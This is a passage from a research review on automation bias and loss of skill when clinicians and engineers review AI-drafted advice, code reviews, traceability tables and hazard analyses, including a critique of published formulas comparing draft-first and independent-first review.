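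Newer trials use language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (title shortened), 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT.

All the doctors in a 2025 trial had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them received ChatGPT's unaltered advice and scored an average of 84.9 per cent. The other half received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases and scored an average of 73.3 per cent. Since the advice on the other three cases contained no planted errors, the drop on the affected cases was probably about twice the overall drop of 11.6 percentage points.

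The doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT, but about 70 per cent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows how much the planted errors worsened the doctors' performance but not whether the doctors would have done better with no advice.

Reading order may also matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians deferred especially strongly to a language model's explanation if they read it before forming their own view. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation of breast-imaging decisions, more training had a very large protective effect (odds ratio 0.09), though the researchers say this needs confirming in larger groups.

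Good advice from a language model can make doctors much more accurate. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a chest pain trial in which, by Stein's account, GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy from 47 to 65 per cent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 per cent for another. Doctors can also make too little use of such advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with a language model scored 76 per cent, against 74 for those without. The model alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it must often have failed to follow correct advice.

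### Colonoscopies after the AI is switched off

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from four Polish clinics where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

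The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed in the clinics that winter could have caused or contributed to the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which has the opposite effect. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust for everything, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

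Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully on days without it, out of a habit formed while using it. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over decades, so a change of habit seems at least as likely. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed at about 0.06, which suggests that the doctors were mainly missing less serious growths.

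A newer Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
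| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse after the AI than before it. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed, but the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The AI had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to depend on it. Together, the two studies make loss of skill a reasonable worry, but the direct evidence is mixed.

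Gan and Gan cite simulator research by Casner and colleagues in which pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. They also cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Writing an FMEA is almost entirely thinking, so long experience may do little to protect the skills of an engineer who has not written one recently. Nobody appears to have tested this on engineers.

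### Reviewing documents over weeks and months

Students at a simulator had seconds to respond, whereas a nuclear safety reviewer may have months. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a US research organisation, considers how far the findings apply to people who use AI summaries and checks to review safety evidence. He acknowledges that direct evidence from such work is limited, so his account is mostly a reasoned forecast.

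Stein expects slow review to help because reviewers have time to look things up, several people usually examine the same submission, and reviewers have to write down reasons that others can challenge. But the written reasons protect quality only if the reviewer has thought them through, and a reviewer can paste in the tool's reasons instead.

More time is probably a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The doctors in Pakistan had over 12 minutes for each short case and still did worse when the advice contained errors. Stein's evidence on time pressure comes from experiments on risky choices, and in one of them time pressure had little effect on choices involving only gains. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used static written cases or structured tasks instead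 of live consultations. This makes them less informative about a doctor with a patient in the room, but closer to the work of someone reading a draft analysis.

More reviewers help if they work separately, just as a separate analysis can catch a designer's mistake. A second reviewer who skims because the first has signed removes most of that benefit. Stein calls this diffusion of responsibility. The several signatures on a British defence safety case report could encourage it, since each signatory may assume that another has checked the rows. Stein also cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer omission and commission errors, while following a procedure did not give the same protection.

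Stein expects habituation to develop over months or years, and it can begin even when reviewers are careful. Suppose a tool produces FMEAs with 500 rows, of which five are wrong, and a conscientious reviewer traces ten random rows in each table back to the design documents. The chance that all ten are correct is about 90 per cent. After ten tables, there is still a 36 per cent chance that the reviewer has never seen a mistake, although the tables contained 50 in total. A reviewer in that position would feel that experience justified checking fewer rows.

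Long submissions add to the temptation to rely on a tool, because nobody can easily keep a whole submission in mind. Stein also worries that an organisation could keep up its output of reviews while its staff lose the ability to do them without the tool. Commission errors seem the most likely to carry over to engineering documents, because participants in the clinical trials made them in response to written advice and without an emergency. The gradual effects are harder to judge because most of the experiments were short. The Norwegian trial ran for more than three years, but it tested doctors on finding polyps rather than reviewing documents. There have been few experiments on engineering documents, and most of them concern software.

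### When less careful checking leaves fewer errors

A drop in vigilance does not have to make the final document worse. Here is an illustration with invented numbers, for a 500-row FMEA:

| | Written by hand | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 50 | 5 |
| Share the reviewer misses | 20% | 60% |
| Errors left after review | 10 | 3 |

The reviewer of the generated table is three times as likely to miss any given error, but the finished table has fewer than a third as many errors. Even if the reviewer signed it without reading it, only five would remain. Skitka's students likewise made more mistakes on the events the aid got wrong but scored better overall. The reviewer may still be complacent, because three of the five errors remain and a reviewer who missed only 20 per cent would have left one.

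However, counting errors gives them all equal weight. Suppose each draft contains one severe error, such as a missing electrical supply, and the others are minor slips. This is plausible for a tool that applies fixed rules, because it avoids copying mistakes but reproduces any omissions in the design model. On average, review of the hand-written table leaves 9.8 minor errors and 0.2 severe ones, while review of the generated table leaves 2.4 minor errors and 0.6 severe ones. The hand-written table is then better if a severe error does more than 18.5 times as much harm as a minor one. For a plant that must not overheat, that ratio could easily be in the thousands.

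With a ratio that high, generated tables end up with fewer severe errors after review only if the tool makes such errors less than about a third as often as people do. A project would have trouble finding out whether it does. If one draft in 50 contained a severe error, whether a person or the tool wrote it, and a team reviewed 20 drafts a year, the team would miss a severe error about once every 12 years with hand-written drafts and once every four years with generated ones. Meanwhile, it would see far fewer mistakes in its tables than before.

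## How engineers check documents that a tool has drafted

The comparison of hand-written and generated FMEAs used invented miss rates of 20 and 60 per cent. The closest real measurements come from software engineering, where researchers have given people machine-drafted documents with known errors and counted the errors that remained after review.

### Tables that link requirements to tests

A *traceability matrix* is a table that shows which test checks which requirement. Suppose the two-pump system must restart within ten seconds of a power cut, and the table wrongly links this requirement to a test that only measures flow. The requirement then looks tested, and nobody writes the test it needs. Software can propose links by comparing the wording of the requirements with that of the test descriptions. An analyst then decides which links to keep and searches for missing ones.

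In *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing*, Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues studied how well people correct a table of links between requirements and tests. In 2009 and 2010, they gave such a table to each of 84 software engineering students at two US universities. It covered a small program that formats Java code. The program had 32 requirements and 17 tests, so there were 544 possible links. Only 23 were true, according to an answer key that the researchers had agreed on link by link. The students had about an hour to correct the table, either on paper or with tracing software. Whether they used paper or software made no measurable difference.

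The researchers controlled the precision and recall of the starting tables. *Precision* is the share of listed links that are true, and *recall* is the share of all true links that the table lists. For example, if there are 23 true links in total, a table that lists 30 links, 15 of them true, has a precision of 15/30, or 50 per cent, and a recall of 15/23, or 65 per cent.

| Starting table | Students | Average precision, before and after | Average recall, before and after |
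|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | 26% → 64% | 31% → 65% |
| Low precision, high recall | 26 | 32% → 53% | 72% → 61% |
| High precision, low recall | 14 | 76% → 61% | 29% → 53% |
| High precision, high recall | 34 | 75% → 73% | 72% → 64% |

(The dividing line between low and high is 50 per cent.)

Students who started with the worst tables improved them greatly, while those who started with the best tended to make them worse. This second group deleted true links, overruling the tool when it was right, which is the opposite of over-trust. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because a careless student would have handed in the good table unchanged. The damage was small, at a net loss of fewer than two true links per student.

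A simpler explanation is that the students worked to roughly their own standard whatever draft they received. Someone who ignored the draft and always reached a recall of about 60 per cent would improve a table that started at 31 per cent and worsen one that started at 72 per cent. The results look much like this, and the differences in final recall between the four groups were small enough to be due to chance. A nearly perfect table also has little room to improve. The students who started with the best tables still finished with the highest precision, and with about the same recall as those who started with the worst.

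The 26 students whose tables contained most of the true links and many false ones showed more sign of over-trust. They removed a lot of false links, but nearly half of the links they handed in were still false. They also deleted true links, and their recall fell by 11 points. This matters because developers of tracing tools often prefer long lists, assuming that an analyst can delete whatever is wrong. *TraceLLM* (2026), which presents a tool based on language models, still makes this assumption.

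Fourteen students reported putting most of their effort into checking the links they were given. Their final recall averaged 45 per cent, against 65 per cent for students who reported less effort on this. The difference remained after Dekhtyar and colleagues allowed for the quality of the starting tables. However, they tested 11 factors, including experience and confidence, and this was the only one with a significant effect. If none of the 11 mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 43 per cent chance that at least one would appear to affect recall.

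No student recovered the whole answer key, although between them the students found every true link. In *Towards Overcoming Human Analyst Fallibility in the Requirements Tracing Process*, Cuddeback, Dekhtyar and colleagues (2011) suggest that similar problems may affect other engineering work with decision-support tools. That is plausible, but the students were working on an unfamiliar program, for extra credit that did not depend on how well they did. An engineer who knows the plant would probably delete fewer true links.

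### Warnings against second thoughts

A small follow-up study of activity logs found that students tended to be wrong when they took unusually long over a link or reversed an earlier decision. In *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?*, Chitre, Hayes and Dekhtyar therefore added pop-up messages to the tracing software to warn users that their behavior could lead to an error.

Nine students who worked with the warnings finished with an average recall of 96 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for five students without them. Their precision was also higher, at 16 per cent compared with 8 per cent, but about five in six of their links were still false. They took 82 minutes, compared with 75 for the students without warnings.

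The result is too weak to rely on. The two groups started out equal in size, but more students in the group without warnings did not finish, and those who finished may not have been typical. The researchers also did not record how often the warnings appeared or what students did next, so nobody can tell whether the warnings changed the behaviour they were meant to change.

The reasoning behind the warnings is also doubtful. People take longer over hard cases and change their minds about them more often, so hesitation may be a sign that a link is difficult rather than the cause of the mistake. A message that discouraged an engineer from rechecking a doubtful row in a hazard review could do harm.

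### Code reviews that start from a machine's comments

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested a more experienced group of 29 people, who had an average of 11 years' programming experience. All but one were working developers. They reviewed small programs in which the researchers had planted faults, from misleading documentation to wrong logic. They did 24 reviews without a draft, 24 starting from a draft review by GPT-4, and 24 starting from a draft that listed every planted fault and that the researchers presented as machine-written.

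| | No draft | GPT-4's draft | Complete draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time in minutes (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Reviewer's confidence, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's drafts led to longer reviews but did not help reviewers find more of the planted faults. The reviewers kept 89 per cent of the issues that GPT-4 raised, but two outside developers rated its additional issues as less severe than the planted faults. GPT-4 missed a planted fault that made a program convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

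Neither kind of draft saved time. Even the complete draft had to be read and checked against the code, and the small differences in time and confidence could be due to chance. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) also describes randomised trials at Meta in which reviews took longer when reviewers were shown AI-written patches. The delay disappeared when the software collapsed the patches for reviewers and showed them in full only to the code's author.

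Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers given a draft review by GPT-4 looked mainly at the places it had flagged. Reviewers without a draft commented on 484 different lines in total, while those with one commented on 371. But everyone who reviewed the same program with GPT-4's help received the same draft and kept most of its comments, so their comments would have overlapped even if they had searched the rest of the code thoroughly. The count also measures where reviewers commented, which may differ from where they looked.

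The planted faults are better evidence. GPT-4's drafts already contained 42 per cent of them on average. If the reviewers had found half of the others, they would have reached about 71 per cent, but they reached only 50. This could mean the drafts made them less likely to search further, as Siddique's theory of narrowed search predicts. It could also mean GPT-4 and people notice the same easy faults, so only hard ones were left. Comparing how often the two groups found the faults GPT-4 had missed would help show which explanation is right.

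The experiment is also small. If the detection rate without a draft is 50 per cent, the statistical model is compatible with a true rate of about 33 to 66 per cent with GPT-4's draft. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that the study may be underpowered and ask for replications.

An earlier experiment with 85 developers gives some reason to doubt that drafts narrow what reviewers look for. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020) showed some reviewers an existing comment about one kind of bug. If the bug was of a kind that reviewers do not normally consider, those who saw the comment were more likely to find another example of it and no less likely to find other kinds. However, a single comment is much shorter than a complete draft and does not look like a finished review.

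### Newer studies of AI in code review

No direct replication of Tufano and colleagues' experiment appears to have been published, but several newer studies are relevant to parts of it. The high acceptance of GPT-4's comments may not carry over to everyday work. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. The projects adopted only 16.6 per cent of the code changes that AI agents suggested, a significantly lower rate than for suggestions from people. Leaving a generated comment in a review takes no effort, whereas a developer who adopts a code change has to deal with its consequences. A row in a generated FMEA is probably more like the comment, since a reviewer can keep it by doing nothing.

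Tools newer than GPT-4 still miss many defects. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test on real software projects, the best AI reviewers caught about a third of known defects. Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78 per cent of the time but detected only 8.1 per cent of the defects. A developer who judged it by its comments would think well of it, because the comments don't show what it missed. The systems that the researchers could control did not run the code or use other tools, so agents that do both may perform better.

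Other experiments test how people respond to being told that AI wrote the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers tracked the eyes of people reviewing code with planted faults, some of it labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. The participants spent more time on the labelled code but gave it the same scrutiny. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) found that the author's job title biased reviewers' ratings, but disclosure of AI use did not. Labelling a hazard analysis "AI-generated" may therefore do little to make its review more effective.

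### Real and bogus security threats

The experiment closest to a hazard review comes from computer security, where a threat analysis lists ways an attacker could harm a system. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation*, gave 41 master's students 20 threats to two software systems, half of them real and half bogus. In one bogus threat, an outsider submitted code to a repository whose protection rules would block it.

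The students had to pick out the real threats. Some could ask GPT-3.5 for advice, and some had a diagram of how data flows through the system:

| | Real threats accepted, of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, of 10 | Correct judgements, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram and GPT-3.5 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

The students with GPT-3.5 accepted more threats of both kinds. With GPT-3.5 alone, they made about as many correct judgements as students with no help. With both GPT-3.5 and the diagram, they did little better than chance. All the students with GPT-3.5 took the first advice it gave.

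In safety work, accepting too many hazards may be better than rejecting too many, because a bogus hazard only wastes some of the engineers' time. Students who had only GPT-3.5 to help them rejected fewer than one in ten real threats, while those with no help rejected about one in four. But each group had only about ten students, many of them new to security, and Mbaka and Tuma present the results as a pilot for a study of practitioners. The students also judged a ready-made list, so the pilot could not show whether they would have noticed a missing threat.

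### No such test on safety engineers

No published study appears to have given safety engineers a generated hazard analysis with known errors and counted how many they caught. In studies of language models for hazard analysis, Diemert and Weber graded ChatGPT's answers themselves, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues counted how many generated entries people accepted as valid. Neither result shows how many errors a reviewer would miss. Code review has been studied far more but has a similar gap. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of developers who review AI-written code, still calls for controlled studies of automation bias.

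A first experiment could be small. Researchers could plant ten errors in an FMEA, five wrong rows and five missing rows, and give it to two groups of ten engineers. One group would review the FMEA as it stood, and the other would first write its own. Each group would have 100 chances to catch an error, about enough to distinguish a catch rate of 50 per cent from one of 70 per cent if the catches were independent. They would not be fully independent, because some engineers are better reviewers than others, so a reliable study would need more engineers.

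### A drug maker whose AI never mentioned a legal requirement

In at least one documented case outside the laboratory, a company made an omission error by missing a legal requirement that its AI had not mentioned. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs, in October 2025 and issued a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (FDA, 2026), on 2 April 2026.

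The company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. The FDA found that it had not reviewed these documents properly. The company had also sold its drugs without *process validation*, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product of the required quality. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company said it had not known about the requirement because, in the letter's words, the AI agent "never told you it was required".

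According to the law firm DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), the warning letter was the first in which the FDA cited a drug manufacturer for improperly relying on AI to meet the agency's manufacturing rules. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reports that it was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI.

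The case is weak evidence about competent engineers. The inspectors also found insects and filth in the factory, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes, so it might well have skipped process validation even without AI. The explanation comes from the company itself, and the letter does not include what the company had asked the agent.

As a remedy, the FDA requires an authorised person from the company's quality unit to review and clear anything an AI agent produces. This would catch a wrong specification if the reviewer checked it. But a reviewer who had never heard of process validation could find every generated document accurate and approve the set without noticing that the validation was missing.

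## Does a machine draft narrow the reviewer's search?

A reviewer who knows that drug makers must validate their processes could still approve a set of documents that never mentions validation, because nothing in the set reminds them of it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, March 2026) builds a theory on this kind of lapse. It argues that the main danger of a generated hazard analysis is that it keeps engineers from considering other hazards. Siddique expresses the argument as a formula, which predicts that an engineer who starts from an AI draft will find fewer hazards than the same engineer working alone.

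Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, is more hopeful, concluding that even a mediocre AI makes work safer because it catches some of what people miss. Both arguments rest on simple arithmetic, using numbers that nobody has measured on safety engineers.

### Four ways a draft could get in the way

A draft suggests what counts as a hazard. If an FMEA of the two-pump system lists only mechanical faults, its reader will probably think of more mechanical faults before thinking of the electrical supply. Siddique assumes that this framing leaves 80 per cent of the possible failures within the reviewer's search. The fault-tree experiments, in which people barely noticed missing branches, give some support to the idea of framing. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened tree, but they still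 did not allow fully for what was missing.

Some people who use language models for this work share the concern. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), an analysis of hazards in the deployment of advanced AI, used a model to propose loss scenarios for each unsafe control action. The researchers present these scenarios as candidates rather than a complete list, and they warn that a model's help can skew which scenarios people consider. Their warning is an informed opinion, since they did not measure the effect. An experiment by Spadini and colleagues suggests otherwise, because a comment about one kind of bug did not stop code reviewers from finding other kinds.

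Checking a draft also takes effort that could have gone into searching. Siddique assumes that reviewers spend 70 per cent of their effort on the draft's entries, which leaves 30 per cent for finding new ones. In the code review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, people with a complete draft spent 17 minutes on average reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those without one. But the reviews that began with a complete draft took longer overall, so the extra time may not have been taken from searching.

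Engineers may also doubt a finding of their own because the draft omits it. Someone who suspects that both pumps share a supply might reason that the tool had the wiring diagram and would have flagged the problem. Siddique assumes that engineers keep 70 per cent of such findings. The evidence for this effect is indirect. Clinicians often follow an aid's wrong advice, but that shows deference to what the aid states, not to what it omits. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned study of peer review that will provide more direct evidence. It will count the cases in which reviewers correctly identify a problem and then, after seeing AI feedback, drop it or play it down without good reason.

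Finally, managers may shorten the review schedule. Siddique gives the example of a cut from 40 hours to 24. A manager who sees a draft appear in minutes has an obvious reason to make such a cut. If the shorter review misses more hazards, the finished table does not show it, so nothing discourages further cuts. Siddique offers no data on how often managers make such cuts. This is the easiest of the four problems to prevent, because a project can keep its original schedule.

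### Working through the formula

Siddique supposes that an engineer working alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards and that the AI alone finds 65 per cent. Multiplying the four factors gives the share of normal search ability that a reviewer keeps after reading the draft:

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

The final analysis then contains everything the AI found, plus whatever the reviewer finds among the rest:

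0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

If the system has 100 hazards, the AI lists 65 and misses 35. An engineer who searched as thoroughly as they would without the AI's draft would find about 30 of those 35, for a total of 95. A reviewer whose search is weakened by the draft finds three, for a total of 68, although the same person would have found 85 without any help.

Siddique chose the four factors for illustration and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The scores of 85 and 65 per cent are also assumptions, although the first is close to the estimated share that each of the two British defence contractors found.

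The loss of attention causes most of the drop. Framing alone would lower the total from 95 hazards to 89, and the loss of attention lowers it further to 72. Doubt and the shorter schedule then remove only two hazards each, because the reviewer is hardly searching by that point.

According to Siddique, the conclusions hold for a wide range of values. That is true in one respect. If each factor were 0.9 instead, the reviewer would keep 66 per cent of normal search ability and the total would be 84.5, still slightly below 85. Four small losses are therefore enough to cancel the benefit of this particular tool. A better tool leaves much more room:

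| Share of hazards the AI finds alone | Search ability the reviewer must keep to match an unaided engineer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 82% |
| 65% | 67% |
| 75% | 47% |
| 80% | 29% |
| 84% | 7% |

### Errors in the published comparison

With Siddique's four factors, draft-first review (reading the AI's analysis before forming a view) matches the unaided engineer only if the AI alone finds about 84 per cent of the hazards:

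0.85 × (1 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 × 0.85) ≈ 0.84

The paper gives this threshold as 0.74, which would be right only if reviewers kept half their search ability. The mistake matters because Siddique wants safety assessors to ask whether a tool reaches the threshold. A tool that found 78 per cent would pass at 0.74, but the formula predicts that its reviewer would end up with 80 per cent, five percentage points less than when working alone.

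Siddique recommends independent-first review, in which engineers complete their own analysis before they see the AI's, and gives it a score of 0.88 against 0.68 for draft-first review. But the higher score assumes three engineers and the lower one assumes a single engineer. The same formulas give a fairer comparison:

| | One engineer | Three engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Draft-first | 0.68 | 0.73 |
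| Independent-first | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Independent-first review still leads by about 15 points. With one engineer, though, its score is just under the 0.85 the engineer would reach alone. That cannot be right, because the combined list includes everything the engineer found.

The problem is how the formula handles shared blind spots. Under the formula, people and AI tend to make the same mistakes on 30 per cent of hazards, and everyone misses 40 per cent of those, or 12 per cent of all hazards. The engineer's 85 per cent success rate is then applied only to the other 70 per cent. An engineer with these blind spots, working alone, would find at most 77.5 per cent of all hazards, and adding the AI gains about seven points over that figure. The draft-first formula leaves out blind spots, and including them would lower its score further.

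Siddique's highest score, 0.90, goes to an arrangement in which one engineer finishes an analysis and then asks the AI to look for gaps:

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 0.90

One of the two 0.7s is the share of the AI's correct suggestions that the engineer accepts. The other allows for the engineer's list narrowing the AI's search. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides some evidence that earlier material can narrow an AI's judgment in this way. In that study, a model assessed many comments on a scientific paper in a single conversation. Once it had misunderstood what one paper was about, it could not judge later comments on their merits. A project could reduce this risk by giving the AI the design documents without the engineer's list.

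The score of 0.90 also depends on the engineer getting the full 40 hours. If managers cut the time to 24 hours here as well, and the engineer's finds shrank in proportion, the score would fall to 0.67, slightly worse than draft-first review. A tight schedule does more harm when people do most of the searching, so a project that adopts independent-first review has to protect their time.

Engineers tend to notice the obvious hazards early, so a shorter search probably finds more than a proportional share. If each undiscovered hazard has the same chance of being found in every hour of searching, an engineer who finds 85 per cent of hazards in 40 hours would find 68 per cent in 24, rather than the 51 per cent that proportional scaling gives. Applying the same assumption to the reviewer's search time raises the draft-first score only from 0.68 to 0.71. However, the formula is too generous in assuming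 that reviewers keep every correct entry in the draft, since the students who corrected traceability matrices often deleted true links. If reviewers dropped one correct entry in ten, the original score of 0.68 would fall to about 0.62.

### How much searching do reviewers still do?

Tufano and colleagues' experiment allows a rough estimate of the number that matters most in the model. GPT-4's drafts contained 42 per cent of the planted faults, and reviewers finished with 50 per cent with or without a draft. Putting these figures into Siddique's formula gives:

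(0.50 − 0.42) / (0.58 × 0.50) ≈ 0.28

On this estimate, the reviewers kept 28 per cent of their search ability. Siddique's factors give 17 per cent without the shorter schedule, which does not apply here because the reviewers with drafts took no less time. GPT-4 alone did nearly as well as the reviewers, so the draft did not make the final result worse.

The estimate is very uncertain. It mixes a median with an average, and the experiment was so small that the true value could be anywhere from zero to about 83 per cent. It also assumes that the faults GPT-4 missed were no harder for people to find than the others.

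Another comparison in the same experiment suggests that a short, accurate draft did not narrow the reviewers' search. The programs had an average of four planted faults each. Reviewers without a draft found about two of these and raised nearly six other issues. Reviewers with the complete draft, which listed only the planted faults, kept all of those faults and also raised nearly six other issues.

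GPT-4's drafts were longer, with almost nine issues each, and reviewers added fewer than five of their own. Some of that drop occurred because GPT-4 had already listed issues that the reviewers would otherwise have raised. Still, longer drafts may well narrow the search more, and a generated FMEA can have hundreds of rows.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports an experiment on searching for rare cancers in which a computer aid marked suspicious areas on the images. Participants who searched an image before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the marks from the start, without raising more false alarms. Searching an image differs from imagining how a plant could fail, but the result supports Siddique's view that the same aid can work better or worse depending on when people see it.

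Reviewers may not choose to examine the work themselves before seeing a machine draft, even if that order is better. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two tools at the company WirelessCar Sweden. Developers generally preferred the one that gave them an AI review up front to the one that answered questions on demand, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

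A tool could instead encourage reviewers to keep searching after they read its draft. Tetteh and colleagues instruct their model to follow each major section with a question about whether anything is missing, and to list areas where it may have overlooked hazards. This is sensible and easy to do, but a similar reminder to verify did not help Skitka's students. The list is also limited to areas the model can identify, and the worst omissions may be elsewhere.

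### The case for a second pair of eyes

Radpour was responding to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise dangers in scientific laboratories. Zhou and colleagues, who created it, concluded that the models were unsafe to deploy, partly because they identified fewer than 70 per cent of hazards. Radpour objects that this treats the AI as if it worked alone. Suppose a researcher misses 20 per cent of hazards and an AI misses 30 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, the share that both miss is:

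0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

Adding an AI that misses 30 per cent of hazards would cut the share missed from 20 per cent to 6. An AI that missed 40 per cent would still cut it to 8. The benefit is greatest when people perform worst. If a tired researcher on a night shift misses half the hazards, the first AI would cut the share missed to 15 per cent. Radpour argues that software does not get tired or grow used to risky shortcuts after months of routine. Its false alarms waste time, but a missed hazard can cause a disaster.

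Radpour is right that a checker can be worse than the person it checks and still be useful. If the researcher searches as hard as before and discards no correct findings, the AI's additions cannot leave the list less complete. The size of the benefit, however, depends on how many of the researcher's misses the AI shares:

| Share of the researcher's misses that the AI also misses | Share of all hazards that both miss |
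|---|---|
| 30% (independent mistakes) | 6% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 100% | 20% |

Siddique's assumptions about shared blind spots would raise the 6 per cent to about 16:

0.12 + 0.70 × 0.06 ≈ 0.16

An engineer and an AI are likely to overlap somewhat in hazard analysis, because they usually read the same design documents. Language models have also learned from what engineers wrote, including their habitual omissions.

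Evidence from other fields is more encouraging. In the usability study, inspectors and Gemini missed fewer of the same problems than chance would predict. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), human reviewers of data analyses raised 271 issues that all four AI agents missed. Finding many of these required knowing the subject or correctly interpreting a statistical result. People therefore find problems that AI does not, and running four agents is a poor substitute for asking a person.

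Radpour acknowledges that people have to act on the AI's warnings. If the researcher accepted only 70 per cent of the AI's correct additions, the pair would miss 10 per cent of hazards instead of 6. The researcher might also search less carefully, knowing that an AI will check the work. If their mistakes were independent, the researcher's success rate could fall from 80 to 33 per cent before the pair did worse than the researcher had done alone. If the AI shared 80 per cent of the researcher's misses, the rate could fall only to 75 per cent.

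### What would settle the disagreement

Radpour's multiplication applies when the person and the AI search separately, while Siddique's pessimistic result applies when the person reads the AI's draft first. The two largely agree on separate searches, since Siddique's highest score also comes from an engineer who works first and an AI that then looks for gaps. Using Radpour's 6 per cent to justify draft-first review would be a mistake, because doing so assumes that people search just as well after reading a draft as before.

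Whether draft-first review beats an unaided engineer depends mainly on how many hazards the AI finds and how many of the rest the reviewer finds. With Siddique's starting scores, the reviewer has to find 20 of the 35 hazards the AI missed to match an unaided engineer. Nobody has counted how many of the missed hazards safety engineers find when they review a draft. If those 35 are harder than average, so that an engineer who hadn't seen the draft would find only 70 per cent of them, the reviewer would have to keep 82 per cent of normal search ability instead of 67 per cent.

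The AI's share is also unknown, and the automotive benchmark by Wu and colleagues does not measure it. Today's best models may already find more than 84 per cent on some systems, but this would be hard to prove because the score depends on the experts who write the answer key. Even in the Wu benchmark, pairs of engineers trained on the same rules agreed on only about 90 per cent of annotations before a senior colleague settled the rest.

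With a much better AI, engineers who started from its draft would find more hazards than they would unaided, but a separate search would still help. If the AI found 90 per cent of hazards, a reviewer who kept only a tenth of their normal search ability would finish with about 91 per cent. An engineer who searched separately and found 85 per cent would bring the total to 98.5 per cent if their mistakes and the AI's were independent. That would leave between one and two hazards in 100 unfound instead of nine.

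A fair test also has to give everyone the same amount of time. The planned peer review study compares AI feedback with an unaided second look of equal length, and a test of hazard analysis needs the same control. An engineer who finishes an analysis and then spends ten hours on the AI's list may well find more hazards, but might have found just as many by spending those ten hours on the wiring diagrams.

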